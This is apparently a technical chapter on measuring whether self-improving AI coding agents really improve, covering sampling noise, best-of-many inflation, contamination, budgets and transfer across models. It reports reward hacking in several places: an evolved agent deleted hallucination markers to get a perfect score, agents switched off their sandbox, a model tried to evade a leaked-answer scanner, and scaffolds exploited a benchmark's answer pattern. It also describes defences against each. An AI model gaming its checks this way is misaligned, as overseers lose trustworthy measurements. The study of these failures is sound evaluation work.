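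Still, a rate of 32% is high, and it comes from Weco AI's test of its own agent. The company built both AIDE² and SpecBench, so results from another group would be valuable. The private scores also become less reliable with use, because AIDE²'s improver reads the grades of earlier agents before it writes the next one. After 99 proposals, the search may have begun to fit the private data too.

Unseen tasks don't help when the measurement is broken. The agent that removed the markers would probably have scored 2.0 on any number of new tasks, because the detector would have found no markers on any of them. A bypassed sandbox or a dropped call limit also carries over to new tasks. Hidden tests can therefore supplement a protected evaluator but can't replace it.

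### Reading the edits

A person who reads each edit can notice a deleted log entry or a task name in a prompt. Reading every edit is practical when a search accepts seven rewrites, but much less so when it keeps dozens of working agents. Edits to logging, test running, time limits or permissions deserve attention first, along with any edit that causes a sudden jump in the score.

Reviewers can still miss problems when they read an agent's edits. The edit that removed the markers looked like a formatting cleanup, and a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it. It helps to give reviewers a list of the lines the evaluator depends on, and to have ordinary code raise an alarm whenever one changes.

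SOL-ExecBench uses a language model to read every submission before it runs and look for exploits too complex for fixed rules to catch. Xia and colleagues use a critic to do the same for scaffold edits, though its benefit is still unclear.

Asking the agent to criticise its own work is less reliable. The workshop study tested this method, called retrospection, by triggering the critique either at random or after a large jump in the public score. It cut reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently reduce reward hacking, which increased in some settings.

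### Keeping the lineage

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every version of the agent with the change that produced it. Sakana AI says this record made it quick to find that the markers had been removed. The agent with the perfect score was only two edits from the seed, so a reviewer had few changes to check.

Repairing the damage also requires a complete record of the agent's edits and which version each one came from. If an early edit broke the measurement, every descendant may have inherited the fault, which would make their scores unreliable too. A builder with this record can go back to the last sound version and retest the descendants with a corrected evaluator. Otherwise there may be no way to tell which later gains were real. The record doesn't prevent gaming, though, and it helps only once someone suspects a problem. A perfect score or a large gain from a small edit is a good reason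 to check.

### Running everything in a sandbox

The last defence is to limit the damage an agent can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox kept its agents from modifying the host machine, and Zhang and colleagues didn't use the discovered agents in real development work. These precautions matter even when no agent is trying to cheat, since an ordinary bug in a tool the agent wrote can delete files.

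A sandbox does not make the score correct. The agent that removed the markers did so inside one, by editing files it was allowed to edit. The revisions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also showed that a sandbox can't reliably restrict a program that can switch it off. The system that starts the agent has to impose the restrictions, with no setting in the agent's own code that can relax them.

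## Checking a claim that an agent improved itself

A higher score doesn't always mean that an agent improved itself, even if the agent hasn't gamed the score and the evaluator works as intended. The gain may come from chance, choosing the best of many versions, testing on the same tasks used in the search, extra computation, benchmark tasks that were in the base model's training data, or help from outside the agent. The first checks need only simple arithmetic on the published numbers, but later ones can require new runs or a close reading of the prompts.

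The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good system to practise on because its developers published their task lists, prompts and costs.

### Sampling noise

If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, and the attempts are independent, the score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An agent's measured score will usually be within two standard errors of its true success rate. For an agent that truly solves 20% of tasks, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points on 60 tasks and 2.8 on 200.

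On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain from 20.0% to 50.0% is far larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about 4.5 points with 200 tasks for each agent. The evidence that self-editing caused the gain is weaker. The full system beat the version with a fixed improver by 11 points, a little over two standard errors. On Polyglot, the gap was 10 points, or five tasks out of 50, which is about one standard error.

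The formula covers only the final test. Two runs of the same search also produce different agents, and measuring that variation requires repeating the search. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. Their conclusion that the method gives consistent and reproducible results is fair for Polyglot, but they report no repeat runs on SWE-bench, and none for the reduced versions on either benchmark.

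### The best of 80 identical agents

Suppose a search produces 80 versions of an agent, and none is better than the seed. Each has a true pass rate of 20% and attempts 60 tasks. The average version solves 12 tasks, but the search reports the best one. Its expected score is roughly

p + z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is the average size of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For k = 80, z is 2.43, so the best score is about 20 + 2.43 × 5.16 = 32.5%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 33.2%, or 20 tasks out of 60. The builder could announce a rise from 20% to more than 32%, and the agent would be no better than before.

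The same formula shows how the inflation depends on the number of versions and tasks. The true pass rate is 20% in every cell:

| Tasks per version | Best of 10 | Best of 80 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27.9% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| 200 | 24.4% | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| 500 | 22.8% | 24.3% | 25.4% |

To detect this kind of luck, the builder has to retest the winner with fresh attempts. In the example with 80 versions and 60 tasks, the winner's score would then fall back to about 20%. Repeating the whole search would not reveal the luck, because the best of many noisy scores is fairly stable. The winning score in the example would vary by only two or three points from one search to the next, so a search that improved nothing would look reproducible. The small spread across the three Polyglot runs therefore doesn't show how much of the gain was luck.

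Luck can't explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. An agent had to solve more than 40% of its first 60 tasks to reach the 200-task test. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20%, the chance that even one would reach that test is below 1%. But luck may have influenced which of the good agents scored highest. If ten agents with a true success rate of 45% each attempted 200 tasks, the best would score about 50%.

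Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this problem in searches for scaffolds that solve AIME mathematics problems. The searches scored each scaffold on three passes over the problems. When they retested the chosen scaffolds ten times, the validation scores fell, and ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary search, no longer appeared to differ from a baseline that asked a model for many scaffolds independently and kept the best. On the test problems, all the searches did worse than a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote over several answers.

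### Search tasks used again as test tasks

Retesting the winning agent on the same tasks removes luck from its score, but the agent may still suit those tasks better than others. Xia and colleagues attribute this to adaptive reuse, in which the edits proposed in one round depend on how earlier versions did on the same tasks. Over many rounds, the improver has many chances to learn what scores well on those tasks.

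The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% on SWE-bench was measured on tasks already used in its search. Its Polyglot score gives an idea of how much this can matter, as it fell from 38.0% on the search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark percentages fit Polyglot's 225 exercises, 50 of which were search tasks. If the full score includes the earlier results on those 50, the best agent solved 28.6% of the other 175 and the seed agent solved 14.3%. The gain over the seed would then be about 14 points on those 175, more than half of the 24-point gain on the search tasks.

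Zhang and colleagues used subsets because full evaluations are expensive, and they chose the 60 SWE-bench tasks to represent the whole benchmark. They also argue that the gains are general because the evolved agents beat the seed on other models and benchmarks. Both arguments are reasonable, but they could have afforded a direct test on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the search never used. At $350 for 60 tasks, running the seed and the best agent on all 300 would have cost about $3,500, or 16% of the $22,000 spent on the search. The actual cost would have been somewhat higher because the best agent does more work per task.

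*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a stricter design. It splits every benchmark into training and held-out tasks, and adds tests on five benchmarks that the first stage of the search did not use. Each training batch mixes tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit has to work for all of them, and the search is less likely to keep one that suits only one codebase.

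### Unequal budgets

A matched-budget test compares agents by giving every method the same amount of computation for the search, the same amount for each task afterwards, and the same feedback.

The full Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed improver or without an archive cost $10,000 each. For $22,000, the researchers could have run the fixed-improver version twice and kept the better result.

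Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable, even at a higher cost, to one that stagnates at a lower level. But the comparison should test whether the cheaper versions would have stagnated at an equal budget. The log partly supports their claim, since the fixed-improver version gained little after its early iterations. They also point out that Polyglot is far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks, that model prices are falling, and that expert engineers cost money too. Those are good arguments that the method is practical, but the budgets in the comparison are still unequal.

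The second budget, for running the agent on each task, is harder to notice. Part of the best SWE-bench agent's gain may come from test-time scaling, since it drafts several fixes for each task. Zhang and colleagues state that better agents cost more to run, but that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. This doesn't show how much the extra spending helped the best agent.

Comparing strategies at only one budget can give a misleading ranking, even if each strategy gets the same budget. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary search strategies on five optimisation tasks, varying both the number of independent starts and the number of iterations per start. The ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty. On another, the usual number of iterations was too high,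 and spending the same money on more starts would have produced more progress.

Simple baselines can do surprisingly well when given the same budget. Gideoni and colleagues spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A slightly more complex baseline, which showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the results are better evidence that the methods perform similarly than that the baselines are superior.

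### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if the base model's training data included its problems or solutions. Comparing a seed agent with its descendant reduces the effect of contamination because both use the same model, but a better editing tool can also help the model apply a fix it memorized.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keep 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

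To check the tests, engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. The fault rate for the whole benchmark is lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up about a sixth of the benchmark.

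To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, varying its approach to draw out details that could have come only from training. Every model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code change for a problem in Django, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a comment from a fix in Astropy, and Gemini 3 Flash produced another Django fix from the task's identifier alone.

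All three of those problems are among the 200 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's published list. The models that recalled them are newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model the search used, so this doesn't prove that the search benefited from recall.

OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", although researchers continued to publish results on it through September 2026. SWE-bench Verified can still help a builder compare two scaffolds on the same base model. A high score on it is weak evidence of programming skill, because the model may have seen the answers and some of the tests reject correct work.

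### Help from outside the agent

The last check is where the improvements came from. A stronger model may have diagnosed the failures, a person may have written hints into the prompt, or the improver may have read information that the agent would never have in normal use.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 could read the official tests when it proposed a change. Some SWE-bench tests require details that appear nowhere in the problem description, so o1 could have included those details in its feature request.

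Zhang and colleagues reply that their manual check found no memorised tests and that improvements found on one task or model often helped on others. The published edits support their reply, because a string-replacement command or a summary of old messages contains nothing about a particular test. A search in which o1 saw only the failed attempt would show how much the tests helped it choose those edits.

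Hints from people can matter just as much. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle-packing problem with its default prompt, which gives the best known result and advice on where to place large and small circles. All three runs reached the bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published. With a prompt that left out most of this advice, only one run in three did. If two methods start from different prompts, comparing them may measure the difference in advice rather than in search.

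After these checks, the best-supported claim about the Darwin Gödel Machine is that its search turned a weak agent into a much better one, though the 30-point gain on SWE-bench probably overstates the gain on new tasks. The claim that the agent got better because it edited itself has much less support. It depends on gaps of 10 and 11 points between searches with different budgets, and o1 supplied the ideas in every search.

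### Five attempts against an evolved scaffold

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether evolving a scaffold beats simply trying each task several times. (This is not the Wang of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.) They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same scaffold, whose only tool was a shell, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

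- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** gives each new attempt a summary of the previous one.
- **Harness evolution** runs all the tasks once per round and edits the shared scaffold between rounds. The researchers used Agentic Harness Engineering, the system of Lin and colleagues.
- **Harness scaling** edits the scaffold separately for each task, between attempts at that task.

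Agentic Harness Engineering switched off the part of its system that looks in outside sources for scaffolds tuned to the benchmark, so that any gain would have to come from the system's own search.

In one experiment the agents received no test results, so a model had to judge its own attempts. In the other, each method could use the official tests as feedback and to choose its final answer or scaffold. These are averages over the three models, in percent:

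| Method | No test results: pass@1 | Test results: pass@1 | Test results: solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution ended slightly below the scaffold it started from when it had no test results. With test results, it gained about two points, while parallel sampling gained more than 14.

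The gap between 82.0% and 69.7% overstates the difference between the methods. For parallel sampling, the researchers used the official tests to pick a successful attempt, so a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The pass@1 figure for harness evolution involves no such selection. The last column counts both methods the same way and shows a gap of 3 points, which comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution was slightly ahead, at 89.3% against 87.1%. Still, the experiment shows that making several attempts can produce as large a gain as the search did, so a paper that omits this baseline hasn't shown that its gain came from a better scaffold.

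Parallel sampling also has a practical drawback, because it needs five attempts at every future task and a way to recognise the right one. An evolved scaffold needs extra compute only during the search, provided that it doesn't make the agent do more work on each task. It would be the better choice if its gain carried over to new tasks.

To test that, the researchers divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 held-out tasks. The pass rates on the held-out tasks were:

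| Base model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The average didn't change. Many of the edits were sensible, such as reminders to save files early and to check the result before stopping. But the researchers found that most of them recorded fixes that a competent agent could work out during a single attempt, while a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved. Many of the most specific fixes came from harness scaling, which wrote facts about particular datasets into the prompt.

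With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, random variation could hide a real gain of a few points. The unchanged starting scaffold scored 59.4% with GPT-5.4 mini in one experiment and 56.9% in another. The experiments also covered only one evolution system, with one attempt per task in each round, whereas Lin and colleagues used at least two. Doubling the budget to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help, since the held-out score was 63.0%, against 63.3% for the starting scaffold.

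Other groups have found gains on held-out tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports that an evolved scaffold for Qwen3.6-27B improved results on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks tested, averaged over three attempts per task. Wang and colleagues themselves found large gains on long games, where they edited the scaffold separately for each game. Whether evolution beats a simple baseline seems to depend on the tasks and on how much room for improvement the starting scaffold leaves.

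### Splitting a gain into three parts

Held-out tasks can measure how much of a gain carries over, but not what caused it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a gain on the search tasks into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder by building two extra versions of the agent. One is the starting agent, given as much computation per task as the evolved agent uses, for example through repeated attempts and a vote. The other is the evolved agent with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled.

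Suppose the four versions score as follows:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40 |
| Starting agent with the evolved agent's computation | 50 |
| Evolved agent without its shortcuts | 58 |
| Evolved agent | 70 |

The total gain is 30 points. Test-time scaling accounts for T = 50 − 40 = 10 of them and overfitting for O = 70 − 58 = 12. The remainder is G = 58 − 50 = 8. The three parts always add up to the total gain.

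An AI agent builds the two extra versions, and a person reviews how it matched the computation and which mechanisms it disabled. The method divides the gain into parts only if the gain is statistically significant. O is a lower bound because the audit can miss shortcuts. G is an upper bound on real improvement for the same reason.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, using Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and Agentic Harness Engineering. The gain was significant in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of it and test-time scaling for 14%, and together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. The averages hide very different results for the four benchmarks. Grouping the published figures by benchmark gives:

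| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one question) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, where shortcuts were easy to find. In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and that option is always the right answer. All three evolution systems found this pattern and either prompted the model to prefer that option or chose it in code without calling the model.

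This shortcut also works on the held-out questions, because the benchmark's designers used the same construction throughout. One evolved agent correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with that option but only 22 of the other 71. The agent mostly learned how the test was written, so its overall score on new questions overstates its improvement in mathematics.

In an even more extreme case, on ALFWorld, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program for a very small model, and the program never called the model. It looked for objects in a built-in list of likely places, and solved every task used in the search and 93.3% of the held-out ones. The improver was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which may have already known the simulator. The program is useful for solving ALFWorld, but it doesn't show that the scaffold helps the small model reason.

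Choosing the final scaffold by its score on a separate validation set raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness settings and lowered it in 6.

The remainder doesn't prove that a gain will carry over either. On SWE-bench Verified, two Meta-Harness scaffolds had a remainder of 100% and still did worse than the starting agent on held-out tasks. The split also depends on judgement, because reviewers can disagree about whether a rule is a shortcut or useful knowledge. One scaffold warned the model when its code change grew beyond 12 added lines, because successful fixes in the search had been small. Ding and colleagues count that as overfitting, though some programmers would call it reasonable advice. The method works best alongside a held-out test.

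### A checklist

1. Find the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the number of versions tried. If the report leaves out any of these, treat the size of the gain as unknown.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the two scores. A gain smaller than two standard errors needs more runs.
3. Calculate the score that the best of that many identical agents would reach by luck, and compare the winner with that figure as well as with the seed.
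4. Run the seed and the winner again with fresh attempts, under the same conditions and with the same model version.
5. Test both on tasks that neither the improver nor the selection rule has used. Check how the report uses the term "held-out", because some authors apply it to tasks that decided which edits to keep.
6. Give the seed the winner's computation per task, through repeated attempts and the same way of choosing an answer. Without official tests at deployment, don't use them to choose here.
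7. Compare search methods at the same cost and with the same feedback, at two or three budgets and with several runs each. Include independent sampling from the model.
8. Check whether the benchmark's solutions were public before the model's training ended. If they were, repeat the comparison on newer or private tasks.
9. List everything that came from outside the agent, including stronger models, human hints, official tests and scaffolds found online. Remove each one and rerun the search if the budget allows.
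10. Read the final scaffold for task names, answers and rules that fit only one benchmark, then disable them and measure the score again.
11. For a claim that the agent improved *itself*, run the same search with a fixed improver of good quality and an equal budget. If the two searches end at about the same score, the gain came from the search and not from self-editing.

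## Testing a discovered design on other models and tasks

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark show whether a gain holds for one model doing one kind of work. Builders usually need to know more, because a new model may replace the old one within months and a search can cost thousands of dollars. Researchers therefore keep the discovered scaffold fixed and change the base model, the benchmark or the kind of work. The same scaffold can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that a design "transfers" means little unless its developers say which test it passed.

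In an early test, Hu and colleagues moved agents that Meta Agent Search had discovered in 2024 to other models and subjects, and reported that they still beat hand-designed agents. The result is encouraging, but many of those agents rely on test-time scaling, which helps almost any model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench search and the best from their Polyglot search, and ran both in new settings without further edits. The last column divides each gain by the standard error of the difference, assuming 200 SWE-bench tasks and 225 Polyglot exercises:

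| Evolved agent | New setting | Seed agent | Evolved agent's score | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 2.2 |
| From SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 9.1 |
| From Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 0.3 |
| From Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 0.3 |
| From SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 3.9 |
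| From Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% | 1.1 |

The gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot are too large to be due to chance. The gain with o3-mini is slightly more than two standard errors. The other three gains could easily be due to chance.

With the seed agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better on SWE-bench than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19.0% against 20.0%). The evolved agent's better editor removed the same limitation for both models, though part of the 40-point gain may come from the agent's extra attempts at each task.

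The Polyglot search ran on o3-mini, whose score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both Claude models already scored above 30.7% with the seed agent, and each solved only about three more of the 225 exercises with the evolved scaffold. The search had apparently fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Polyglot and SWE-bench results that the improvements generalise across models, but only the SWE-bench results support this.

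The base model also seems to have changed in the two tests between benchmarks, because each baseline is the seed agent's score with that benchmark's usual model (o3-mini on Polyglot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench). This makes the SWE-bench agent's success on Polyglot more impressive. It also makes the Polyglot agent's weak result on SWE-bench hard to interpret, because the model, the benchmark or both could be responsible. The Polyglot agent's editor had string replacement too, so that feature alone is not enough for a high score on SWE-bench.

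The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold transferred no better in a similar test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that the scaffold's score fell 3.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro and rose 1.6 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The figures are consistent with samples of 60 tasks, in which case the scaffold would have solved two fewer tasks on the first benchmark and one more on the second.

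### From fixing bugs to working in a terminal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent discovered by the Darwin Gödel Machine would transfer to new programming languages, but not to new kinds of work. They ran a search on Polyglot's Python tasks alone and tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did worse there than an agent from a search on all the languages, but it still clearly beat the seed agent and Aider.

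*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested scaffolds on a different kind of task, and in different programming languages, from those used in the search. VERSE adds tools to an existing improver so that it can try out an edit before submitting it, and lets the improver revise its own prompts and tools. The searches used bug reports from Python projects. On newer tasks in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript, the scaffolds from VERSE scored 3.4 to 12.6 points above the seed, while those from four existing improvers ranged from 1.1 points below it to 4.2 above.

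The researchers then took ten scaffolds that various improvers had evolved on bug fixing with a smaller model, and ran them unchanged on Terminal-Bench. All ten scored below the seed, averaging 32.0% against its 37.1%. In the opposite direction, ten scaffolds evolved on Terminal-Bench averaged 29.9% on bug fixing, against 28.7% for the seed.

A scaffold is built on assumptions about the work it will do. One of the bug-fixing scaffolds sends the agent increasingly urgent reminders to edit a source file, which is poor advice for an agent that has to configure a server. A scaffold can transfer to new work when the search guards against such rules, as Xia and colleagues found when they tested RRSI on office-work benchmarks that their search had not used.

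### Evo-Bench: nine improvers, one base model

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different language models do the improver's job. Every run starts from the same seed, a loop with a shell and a way to submit an answer, and every agent runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The improver can read the agent's logs and scores on 160 validation tasks and rewrite any part of the scaffold, within a limit of 20 evaluations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. The final version then attempts 448 different tasks, whose results the improver never sees.

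The tasks cover search (hard research questions), office work (producing and checking documents) and general assistant work. Search and office work each count for two-fifths of the overall score, and general work for one-fifth.

Many benchmark tasks depend on the model far more than on the scaffold, so Huang and colleagues selected tasks that respond to the scaffold:

1. Four models each evolved scaffolds on 320 separate tasks. The researchers picked 12 varied scaffolds from the 73 versions tested.
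2. All 12 attempted 2,329 candidate tasks from five existing benchmarks.
3. For each task, the researchers computed the correlation between the 12 scores on that task and the 12 scaffolds' average scores on all other tasks.
4. They filtered out 397 tasks with a zero or negative correlation, apart from a few they needed to fill a quota. From the rest, they took the tasks with the highest correlation at each level of difficulty and split them at random into validation and final tasks.

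Suppose three scaffolds average 30%, 40% and 50% on the other tasks. A task that only the best scaffold solves has a correlation of 0.87 with those averages, and a task that only the worst one solves has a correlation of −0.87. The method keeps the first task and drops the second.

This selection makes the benchmark sensitive, but it also makes the gains larger than a builder should expect on ordinary tasks. It may favour some models too. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 wrote scaffolds that the researchers used to select the tasks, and then took the top three places. They may be the best improvers, but the method tends to select tasks on which scaffolds like theirs do well.

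These are some of the scores on the 448 tasks:

| Who wrote the scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (seed) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (lowest of nine) | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
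| People (a different scaffold for each area) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Most of the gain came from search, where the seed had no web tools and the improvers built them. Performance on office work barely improved. On general tasks, evolved scaffolds beat the human-made one by only two tasks out of 64, though Huang and colleagues call this a milestone.

The researchers ran each experiment once. In one run, identical code scored up to 2.2 points apart on the validation tasks, so the half-point gap between first and second place could be noise. They also audited the logs for cheating and found that MiniMax M3 had tried to get around the scanner for leaked benchmark answers. They scored the affected attempts as zero.

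Several improvers submitted versions that scored lower than their best. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the validation tasks at iteration 10, later wrote a faulty check that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and submitted a version that scored 45.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro peaked at iteration 3 and submitted a version about 4 points worse. Automatically restoring the highest-scoring version would have prevented this.

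Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 with budgets of 10 evaluations in 24 hours, 15 in 36 hours and 20 in 48 hours. Scores rose with each increase on both the validation tasks and the final tasks.

The validation result is weaker evidence than the final scores. It averages the best score so far over the iterations, and that average can't fall as a run gets longer, even if the search finds nothing new. But the final scores come from single runs. In the main experiment, Qwen3.7-Max also stopped after 15 iterations and about 200 steps, although its budget allowed 20 iterations and 1,000 steps. Its improvement from the middle budget to the largest must therefore have come from the extra hours or from chance.

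**Other base models.** The paper describes its evolved scaffolds as highly transferable. The experiment behind this claim doesn't move a finished scaffold to a new model, however. The researchers changed the base model and ran the whole search again:

| Base model | Seed | Improver: Qwen3.7-Max | Improver: GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
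| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

This shows that the search works with several base models, but it doesn't test whether a builder can reuse the result. The gains were smaller with the strongest base model. With GLM-5.2 as the base model, Qwen3.7-Max's scaffold lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9, a loss of 17 tasks out of 64.

### Reusable engineering or one model's habits

A search may find sound engineering that any model could use, such as a reliable file editor or a list of the software installed on the machine. Or it may find corrections for the habits of the model it ran on, such as a warning for a model that stops too early. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

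| Test | Reusable engineering predicts | Adaptation to one model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Move the frozen scaffold to a new model | Most models improve | Some improve and others get worse |
| Compare it with a scaffold evolved on the new model | About the same score | The new model's own scaffold wins |
| Search again after the change | Little further gain | A clear further gain |

Several groups report that a scaffold found with one model also improves others. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 that raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold found with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by an average of 9.8 points. The test set apparently had only 18 tasks, so the average gain is less than two tasks per model, though it would be unusual for a useless scaffold to improve all six.

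Lin and colleagues also report gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points in all five alternative settings of the base model, measured on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that had guided their search. They warn that the gains depend on the time limits under which the scaffold evolved. Srikanth and colleagues evolved a research agent with Gemini 3 Flash, and its gains carried over to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on programming contests. The gains were smaller on a set of machine-learning competitions, where the gain with Fable 5 was within one standard error. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports gains of only 1.6 to 4.2 points from transferring designs between OpenAI and DeepSeek models, in both directions.

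*SEAGym* (2026) supports the other explanation. It ran the evolution system of Lin and colleagues separately with three base models, and each model improved with its own scaffold. The scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.5 points but lowered GLM's by 7.3, a drop that would have been missed if each model had been tested only with its own scaffold.

*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) swapped sets of written skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The borrowed skills helped in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.2 points on average, but skills evolved for the model using them did better on average.

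VERSE has the most informative test, because Wang, Ge and colleagues looked at why a scaffold transferred. They tested their ten bug-fixing scaffolds on two models not used in the search. With DeepSeek V3.2, eight of the ten scored below the seed, and the average was 26.5%, compared with 28.1% for the seed. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, the results were mixed, but one scaffold raised the score from 13.9% to 21.0%.

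With the seed, Qwen3-Coder made every code change with a shell command that writes a block of text to a file. Quotation marks in the code often broke the command. The successful scaffold had an editing tool that bypasses the shell, and Qwen3-Coder used it on all 108 tasks. In each of the eight tasks that went from fail to pass, the seed's attempt had failed because of the quotation marks.

The same scaffold raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by less than a point. The editor is about as general as a scaffold edit can be, yet it helped one model a lot and the other hardly at all. How much an edit helps a new model seems to depend on whether that model makes the mistake the edit prevents. That would also explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's editor helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet so much on SWE-bench, while the Polyglot scaffold did little for Claude models that were already ahead of o3-mini.

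### Reuse the scaffold or search again

After a model change, the first step is to run both the seed and the old scaffold on the new model. Checking only that the old scaffold still works may miss that the seed now does better, as it did against eight of the ten scaffolds on DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison needs many tasks. With success rates near 50% and 200 tasks per agent, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so only a gap of about 10 points or more can be told apart from chance. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 tasks per agent.

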